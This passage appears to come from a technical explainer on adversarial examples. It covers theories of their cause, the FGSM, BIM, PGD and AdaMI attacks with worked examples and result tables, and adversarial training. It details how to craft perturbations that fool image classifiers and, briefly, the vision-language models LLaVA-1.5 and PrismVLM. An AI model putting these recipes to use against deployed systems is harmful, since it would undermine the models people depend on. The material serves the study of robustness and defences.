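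Earlier proofs restricted the width of the network. Daniely and Schacham's proof covered ReLU networks in which each layer is small compared with the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) allowed much wider networks, but the width still had to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu allow any width and also treat deeper networks. More recent work, including *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), studies convolutional networks.

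Networks have random weights before training, so these proofs show that vulnerability does not have to come from the data, but not why ordinary training fails to remove it. Montanari and Wu cite one proof for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it assumes at most about √d training examples. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that limit is about 55, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples. The proofs also concern steps along the gradient itself, measured by Euclidean length, rather than the signed step.

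### Patterns that help to predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

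It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful and non-robust. Normal training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can reverse those patterns with a small change to the input.

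Their main experiment tests whether such patterns really predict labels on new images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t.
3. Change the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to t.
4. Label the changed image t, although a person would still see the original class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

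The target was random in one version and depended on the original class in the other, so that every dog, for instance, might get the label "cat". The table gives the accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
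| Altered images, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the labels in the altered sets look wrong to a person, yet the new classifiers did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. The version with fixed targets is the stricter test because it pairs the visible features of a dog, for example, with the label "cat", so a classifier that relied on those features would get real dogs wrong. With random targets, the perturbation may carry a little visible information about the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

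The experiment shows that adversarial perturbations are not always meaningless noise specific to one network. It doesn't show that all of them carry useful patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. Montanari and Wu note that the experiment doesn't conflict with linearity either. A classifier may respond almost linearly to many faint but useful patterns. The features account would then explain where the gradient points, and linearity would explain why a step in that direction works.

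People may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the results, describes tests in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the non-robust patterns are. They built two training sets with another procedure from the 2019 study. The procedure rebuilds each image to keep only the features that a chosen model uses, so an ordinary model gives a non-robust set and a model trained to resist attacks gives a robust one. They then trained networks on both sets, with labels and with methods that learn from images alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, training with labels on the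 non-robust set gave 64.5% of the accuracy that natural images gave. With a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figure was only 14.1%. On the robust set, the figures were 88.0% with labels and 86.1% with the diffusion model.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This narrows the 2019 claim but doesn't overturn it, because Ilyas and colleagues defined useful features as those that help predict labels. Their criticism of a second 2019 result is more damaging. Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on the robust set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that removing non-robust features from the data removes much of the vulnerability. Li and colleagues found only limited robustness when they tested this with AutoAttack.

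### Tests of overlapping features

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features by giving each its own direction, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the interference adds up.

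*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input holds several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so the researchers could recompute the true answer after any change. They trained a linear network that had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. A many-step attack found perturbations that closely matched the direction the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between class representations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. In a linear network such a match is almost guaranteed, because the attack follows the gradient and the calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

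In the control, the network had as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true answer. This network was just as linear as the vulnerable ones, so linearity alone does not create adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that linearity lets gradient attacks work, while the arrangement of features determines which directions are vulnerable.

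The effect was weaker in image classifiers without a tight bottleneck. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it was not aimed at. With only two dimensions before the final layer, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They say superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

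Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on attacked inputs reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so for a ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, which they measured indirectly.

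They also counted active features in the ResNet-18 under attack. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The idea that attacks work by activating many overlapping features therefore fits PGD much better than one-step FGSM.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with 30 strong features standing for robust ones and 70 faint features for non-robust ones. Training on attacked inputs made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while normal training dropped none at two of those levels. However, the design makes this result likely, because the attack could swamp any faint feature, whether or not its direction overlapped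 with others. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, which is more than four times the largest value a faint feature could take.

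## Repeating the step and projecting back

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and some of its signs are wrong by the time the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget. The attacker can correct them by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. The attacker then has to choose the size and number of steps, and needs a way to keep their total within the budget.

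### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. It starts from the clean image and repeats a signed step of size α, clipping the result each time:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The clipping function treats each pixel value separately. If the original value is xᵢ and the step has moved it to x′ᵢ, then on the scale from 0 to 255

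Clip(x′ᵢ) = min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

With a budget of ε = 8, a pixel with an original value of 252 can end anywhere from 244 to 255. The limits depend on the original image, not the previous step, so the total change to a pixel never exceeds ε, however many steps the attacker takes.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one grey level per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for a budget ε of 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. They chose this rule heuristically, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping computation manageable. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge after ε steps, and the extra steps leave some room for correction. With a budget of 16, for example, a value can move the wrong way twice and still reach the edge.

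The same paper introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method. BIM only lowers the probability of the right label, and on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, the result can be as dull as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. The targeted version aims for the class that the model considers least likely for the clean image:

y_LL = the class y with the lowest p(y | x)

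xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y_LL)) )

For a well-trained model, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an aeroplane. The step size and the number of steps are the same as for BIM.

Kurakin and colleagues tested both methods on Inception v3 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack, alongside the paper's one-step results. The clean accuracies differ slightly because the researchers trained the copies of the model for different lengths of time.

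| Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Repeating the step helps much more when the attack has a target. At budgets of 2 and 4 grey levels, BIM does no better than a single step towards the least likely class. Even at 16 grey levels, it leaves 25.9% of the images correctly classified. The right label is among the model's top five guesses for only 28.8%, so BIM usually either pushes the right label out of the top five or fails to move it from first place. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain this pattern. The targeted attack finds an adversarial version within the same budget for nearly all the images that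 withstand BIM.

The repeated attacks make finer changes than FGSM, and these changes are more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With a budget of 16 grey levels, accuracy on the FGSM images was about 36% both before and after printing. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.0% on the BIM images and from 1.0% to 60.0% on the least-likely-class images.

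### A loss with two pixel values

A loss with only two inputs is enough to show why recomputing the gradient matters. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to two pixel values, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

L = d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂

The gradient is (1 − d₂, 0.2 − d₁). At the original image, where both changes are zero, it equals (1, 0.2), so raising either value alone raises the loss. FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1). The straight-line approximation gives a loss of 1.2 there, but the actual loss is 0.2, because the term −d₁d₂ cancels most of the gain when both values rise.

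The table follows BIM with steps of 0.5.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position before clipping | Position after clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −0.8) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

After the first step, the second entry of the gradient becomes negative, so BIM reverses direction and starts decreasing the second value. In steps 3 and 4, clipping returns the first value from 1.5 to 1, while the second continues to decrease within its bounds. A fifth step would move both values out of bounds, and clipping would return them to (1, −1).

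That point is the true maximum. If we fix one value, the loss is a straight line in the other, so the highest loss on the square must be at a corner. The four corners have losses of 0.2, 1.8, 0.2 and −2.2.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used the same update in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and described it in the language of constrained optimisation:

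xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value has its own permitted interval, so clipping every value to its interval gives the nearest allowed image. Under an ℓ2 limit, projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε and keeps its direction.

Their version of the attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), goes as follows:

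1. Choose a random starting point by changing each pixel value by an amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is computing time left, restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs fools the model.

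BIM starts at the clean image, so it gives the same result every time. PGD starts at a random point within the budget, so the attacker can run it repeatedly and get different results. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the random start as the difference between the two methods, and a single setting in Mądry and colleagues' published code switches it on or off. Many papers use the names loosely, so a "PGD" result may come from an attack without a random start.

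The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss. Optimisation methods are usually written for minimising, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function", since descending on −J is the same as ascending on J. In *Mathematics of Data*, lecture notes from the Swiss university EPFL, Cevher (2024) calls the usual name incorrect and prefers "ascent". Cevher also separates the textbook method, which follows the gradient itself, from the repeated signed steps that practitioners prefer.

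Biggio and colleagues used projection before either paper, in their 2013 attack on malware detectors. Each step moved a malicious file's features a fixed distance along the gradient, and projected them back if they went beyond the maximum distance from the original. The attack rescaled the gradient to unit length instead of taking its signs. To keep the search from ending in a flat region far from any real data, where the classifier's score means little, they added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones.

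The loss with two pixel values also shows why the starting point matters. From (−0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, 0.7), and a signed step of 0.5 leads to (0, 1). The loss there is 0.2, far below the maximum of 1.8, and the gradient is (0, 0.2). The attack stops because the first entry gives no direction and the second points out of bounds. With steps of 0.5, about 11% of random starting points get stuck this way, and all the others reach the maximum. Two independent starts both fail only about 1.3% of the time. The clean image is a good starting point for this loss, but it could be a bad one for another loss, and BIM, which always starts there, would then fail on every run.

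Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and many-step attacks on two normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet and a version ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Small random change, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

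A small random change before the single step makes FGSM noticeably stronger, but most of the improvement comes from repeating the step. The comparison does not include a run of the many-step attack from the clean image, so it does not separate the effect of PGD's random start from that of its repeated steps.

### Choosing the size and number of steps

The furthest a pixel value can move is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. To reach the edge of the budget, it must move ε from the clean image, or up to 2ε from a random start, which may be at the opposite edge. The table compares the settings in three papers. One of them, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020), uses a step of 0.15ε for most of its BIM experiments.

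| Attack | Budget ε | Step | Number of steps | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.33ε |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
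| BIM for transfer attacks, Dong | varied | 0.15ε | 10 | 1.5ε |
| BIM for white-box attacks, Dong | varied | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε |

The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 cannot quite cross the full range. A value that starts eight grey levels below the original can rise by at most 14, to six above it. About one value in eight starts too far from the edge it is moving toward, and cannot reach it even if its gradient never changes sign. Twenty steps are more than enough to cross the range and correct wrong moves.

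Some researchers set the step size to ε/T for an attack with T steps. An attack that starts from the clean image then cannot leave the budget, so it only needs to clip pixels to their valid range. But a pixel value must move in the same direction at every step to reach the edge of the budget. The attacker also has to fix the number of steps in advance, because the step size depends on it.

A different drawback of large steps is that they can overshoot a peak in the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the steps don't get shorter near the peak. Suppose the loss for one pixel value is −(d − 0.3)², which peaks at d = 0.3. Starting from 0 with steps of 0.5, the attack alternates between 0.5 and 0. With steps of 0.2, it gets within 0.1 of the peak and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.4. Keeping the best image found so far, instead of the last one, reduces the effect of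 overshooting. Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, adjusts the step size during the run.

Each step takes one gradient computation, so a 20-step attack needs about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. Each restart repeats all the steps, so an attack with 100 steps and 50 restarts computes 5,000 gradients for each image.

### One hundred thousand restarts

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, and a deep network's loss could have many local maxima of very different heights. A single run would then be a poor guide to the worst case. To check whether this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They tested both normally trained networks and networks trained to resist attacks.

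For each image and network, the runs' final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a few steps.

The peaks were far apart. The Euclidean distance between two of them was close to the average distance between two random points within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that average is about 1.4, while the furthest a permitted image can be from the original is 1.74. The perturbations were also nearly at right angles to each other, as random directions in high dimensions usually are. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point within the budget. The dip shows that the peaks were separate rather than points on one plateau.

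Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that a network's training loss has many local minima as its weights vary, but that most of them are about equally good. If the same holds for attacks, an attacker doesn't need to find the global maximum of the loss, because almost any local maximum works about as well.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a "first-order adversary", an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. The name comes from the gradient, which contains the first derivatives. If the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD should resist every attack of this kind. They liken this to cryptography, which protects messages against attackers with limited computing time instead of all conceivable attackers. Networks they had trained against PGD also withstood the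 other attacks they tried, which is some direct evidence for the conjecture.

The restarts do not prove the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used PGD, so their agreement shows that PGD is consistent, but a different gradient method might still do better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their runs could have missed isolated peaks with a much higher loss. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that a gradient search gives a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Exact combinatorial methods find the maximum itself, and convex relaxations, which replace the problem with an easier one, give an upper bound.

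Small differences in loss can also matter. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label, and when an image is close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher peak may be enough to do that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited other researchers to attack one of their robust MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the network's accuracy under some of the white-box attacks on the public leaderboard.

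| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The restarts changed the result for 290 of the 10,000 test images, so one run is not enough to measure robust accuracy precisely, even when the losses are concentrated. Over nearly four years, new attacks fooled the network on only 162 more. The conjecture held up rather well for this network, since PGD with restarts came within two percentage points of the best submitted attack. The submissions included Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients. But this is one small network trained against PGD, and PGD fails badly on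 some other defended models because their gradients are useless to an attacker.

### Why the sign survives repetition

The signed step is the best choice for a single small step under an ℓ∞ limit, but this doesn't prove that it is best for an attack with many steps, because clipping would keep a raw-gradient attack within the budget too. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. A raw gradient can be thousands of times larger for one image than for another, while a signed step of 2/255 always moves each value by two grey levels.

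Using only the gradient's sign also restricts the direction of each step. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that with two pixel values a signed step has only eight possible directions, which may make the result worse than it could be. Repeating the step loosens this restriction. A pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and ends up with a small net change, so the combined steps can move the image in directions that a single step cannot.

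Yang and colleagues compared signed and raw gradients on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 8/255. They tuned the step size separately for each attack. The table shows the network's accuracy after a given number of steps and, in brackets, the share of pixel values at the edge of the budget.

| Attack | 1 step | 3 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PGD | 65.51% (31.7%) | 46.74% (74.5%) | 43.19% (86.9%) |
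| Raw-gradient PGD | 58.74% (24.2%) | 46.70% (47.8%) | 44.54% (59.1%) |
| Raw gradient with unclipped memory | 55.65% (34.5%) | 45.14% (60.1%) | 42.88% (70.6%) |

The raw-gradient attack starts ahead, but the signed attack overtakes it after the third step. By the end, the signed attack has moved far more values to the edge, while many values in the raw-gradient attack have barely moved because their gradients are small. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sign works because it produces larger changes. They support this with a theorem that, for a network with one hidden layer, the upper bound on the gain from a step grows with the size of the change. Because this is only an upper bound, a large change doesn't guarantee a large gain.

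The last row of the table shows that moving values to the edge is not the whole explanation. In this attack, which Yang and colleagues call raw gradient descent (RGD), the attacker keeps a running total of the raw steps and never clips it:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + α · ∇ₓJ(θ, x + clip(δₖ), y)

The attacker leaves the total δ unclipped and clips only a copy of it to compute each gradient and produce the final image. Suppose one value's total is three times the budget ε and another's is just over ε. Ordinary clipping would set both to ε, so one step back would affect them equally. With unclipped totals, a single opposing gradient may bring the second value back inside the budget but leaves the first at the edge. The attack therefore keeps the information about size that repeated clipping discards, and it outperforms signed PGD while leaving fewer values at the edge.

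In 19 seven-step tests on defended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, RGD did better than signed PGD in 17 and equally well in two, but by no more than about 1.2 percentage points. Ordinary raw-gradient PGD did worse than signed PGD in 15 tests and better in four, so the usual advice to take signs has exceptions.

### The sign as a way of rescaling

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, connect the signed step with the methods that programmers use to train networks. Many of these methods divide each entry of the gradient by a measure of its usual size, so that every weight moves at a reasonable rate. Applied to an attack, the change to pixel value i before projection is

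α · gᵢ / √vᵢ

where gᵢ is the current gradient entry and vᵢ measures its squared size. If vᵢ is just gᵢ², the fraction becomes gᵢ/|gᵢ|, which is the sign of gᵢ. Signed PGD is therefore a projected gradient method that rescales each pixel value separately, using only the latest gradient to do so.

Tao and colleagues replace gᵢ² with the average of all the squared gradients so far. This turns the attack into AdaGrad, a well-known training algorithm. Suppose that a pixel value has a gradient of 0.2 at the first step and −0.01 at the second. Signed PGD moves it up by α and then down by α, ending where it began. With accumulated gradients, the first step is again α, but at the second

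vᵢ = (0.2² + 0.01²) / 2 ≈ 0.020, so gᵢ / √vᵢ ≈ −0.07

The value moves back by only 7% of α, and slightly less because AdaGrad also shrinks α as the attack continues. A value whose gradient is small but steady still moves as far as one whose gradient is large and steady. The method therefore still uses the budget of every pixel value, which is the main advantage of the sign under an ℓ∞ limit, but a weak gradient no longer cancels a strong one.

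Their theoretical motive is that signed steps of a fixed size can circle a peak without settling, as in the example with one pixel value. Tao and colleagues cite simple problems on which signed methods never converge. Their attack, AdaMI, combines the new scaling with momentum, a running total of past gradients that later attacks use to improve transfer. They prove that the loss at the average of all the images AdaMI produces approaches the maximum as the number of steps grows.

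The proof assumes that the loss is concave within the budget, which means that between any two points it never falls below the lower of their two values. Tao and colleagues justify this assumption by the small size of the budget. But Mądry and colleagues found such dips between peaks at commonly used budgets, so the guarantee does not apply to the networks they studied. The guarantee is also for the average image across the steps, while the attack returns the last one.

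The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The attacks used the gradients of a ResNet-34, and PGD fooled that model on 98.7% of the images, BIM on 99.6% and the AdaGrad version on 99.8%. These rates leave little room for improvement. The settings also put PGD at a disadvantage because all the attacks used a step parameter of ε/10. Over ten steps, a pixel value in PGD could move at most ε, so one that started on one side of its original value could not reach the limit on the other side.

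The new scaling made more difference on two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. Before the attack, LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.3% of the questions correctly. PGD reduced this to 22.1%, a signed attack with momentum to 20.9% and AdaMI to 18.5%. The same three attacks reduced PrismVLM's accuracy from 56.9% to 26.1%, 26.0% and 21.5%. The signed attack with momentum is the fairest comparison for AdaMI, since the two differ mainly in the scaling. AdaMI lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 4.5 on PrismVLM.

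## Training networks on attacked images

Adversarial training defends a network by running the same attacks during training. The training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Signed gradients reduced the computation enough to make this practical. However, a network trained against a weak attack can remain defenceless against a stronger one.

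### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch, the program

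1. attacks every image while holding the weights fixed;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, while holding the perturbations fixed;
3. updates the weights.

If the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause on an image (the inner maximum) is low enough, no such change can fool the network on that image. But this guarantee depends on the true maximum, which an attack on a deep network may not find.

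For logistic regression, FGSM does find the true maximum. With labels y = ±1, it lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This penalty looks like ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the exponential, so unlike weight decay, it fades once the model classifies an image by a wide margin. When they trained maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

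### Why training can hold the perturbation fixed

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so holding it fixed while computing the weight gradient seems to leave something out. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss within the budget for one image. Suppose that the loss is differentiable in θ, that its gradient is continuous, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

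∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient at the worst-case image is therefore the gradient of the worst-case loss, with no extra term for the movement of δ*.

In an example with one weight θ and one pixel, the loss is J = (θ + δ)², where δ is the perturbation to the pixel and lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 2.25 and a gradient of 3 with respect to θ. A training step on this perturbation with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.2 and reduces the worst-case loss to 1.44.

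Deep networks do not meet all the conditions of the theorem, because units such as the ReLU create points where the loss has no derivative. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points occupy so little of the space that training will practically never land on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. In the example, δ = −1 is a local maximum with a loss of 0.25. If the attack returns that point, the gradient with respect to θ is −1, the training step moves θ to 0.6, and the worst-case loss rises from 2.25 to 2.56. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum has the highest loss. The step then lowers the loss at that maximum, from 0.25 to 0.16 in the example, but the loss may still rise for other perturbations within the budget.

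A training step can also raise the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the worst case. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, if that gradient is nonzero. At θ = 0, δ = 1 and δ = −1 are equally bad, with gradients of 2 and −2. A step against either gradient raises the worst-case loss, because θ = 0 is already the best weight. The corollary therefore needs the added condition that the worst-case perturbation is unique.

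When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD images fell steadily. PGD's local maxima also tend to have similar losses, which makes a failure as bad as the one in the example less likely. But a falling loss under the training attack does not prove that the worst-case loss is falling too. With one-step attacks, the worst-case loss can rise while the loss under the training attack falls.

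### Training against one step

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and attacked images together, with the loss

α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α, the weight on the clean-image loss, to 0.5 as a first guess and did not tune it. On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86–90% of the FGSM images. Because FGSM was used for both training and testing, these results don't show whether adversarial training protects against other attacks. It also lowered the error on clean images, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a large maxout network.

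Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet in 2016. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions, made with one step towards the least likely class. Networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so the researchers drew a random budget of up to 16 grey levels for each image. The table compares an Inception v3 trained this way with an ordinary one.

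| Attack | Ordinary training, 16/255 | Adversarial training, 4/255 | Adversarial training, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 25.2% | 23.2% |

The trained network is 77.6% accurate on clean images and almost as accurate on one-step images. Against repeated attacks with the largest budget, training raises its accuracy by less than one percentage point in one case and lowers it by nearly three in the other. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on images from repeated attacks, but this brought no robustness, and they suspected that it would require much larger models.

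### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, their network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 87.0% of FGSM images with a budget of 16/255. They named this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking.

FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. If the signed gradients for pictures of dogs share a recognisable pattern, a network can learn to classify any image containing that pattern as a dog, whatever the photograph shows. Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack does not use that label.

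Leaking disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that targets the least likely class, which does not need the true label. The network then scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% under attack at 16/255. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations vary more and are harder to recognise. They advise against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. The MNIST network from 2014 had also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000, which was too few for anyone to notice.

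Hiding the true label from the attack does not make one-step training effective against stronger attacks. The network that scored 1.5% under the iterative attack had been trained on images generated without the true label.

### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with a PGD image. The attack took 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. They used only one random start per image, since the image would get a new start the next time it came up in training. The table compares their wide CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training, with a budget of 8/255.

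| Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD fools the FGSM-trained network on every image, so this network is less robust than the one trained only on clean images. Testing with FGSM alone would miss this weakness, because the network classifies 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, a higher share than of clean images. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack only for small perturbation budgets, where its images are close to those from PGD.

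They also tested the PGD-trained networks with other attacks. One runs PGD on a loss introduced by Carlini and Wagner. Another uses PGD images computed on an independently trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
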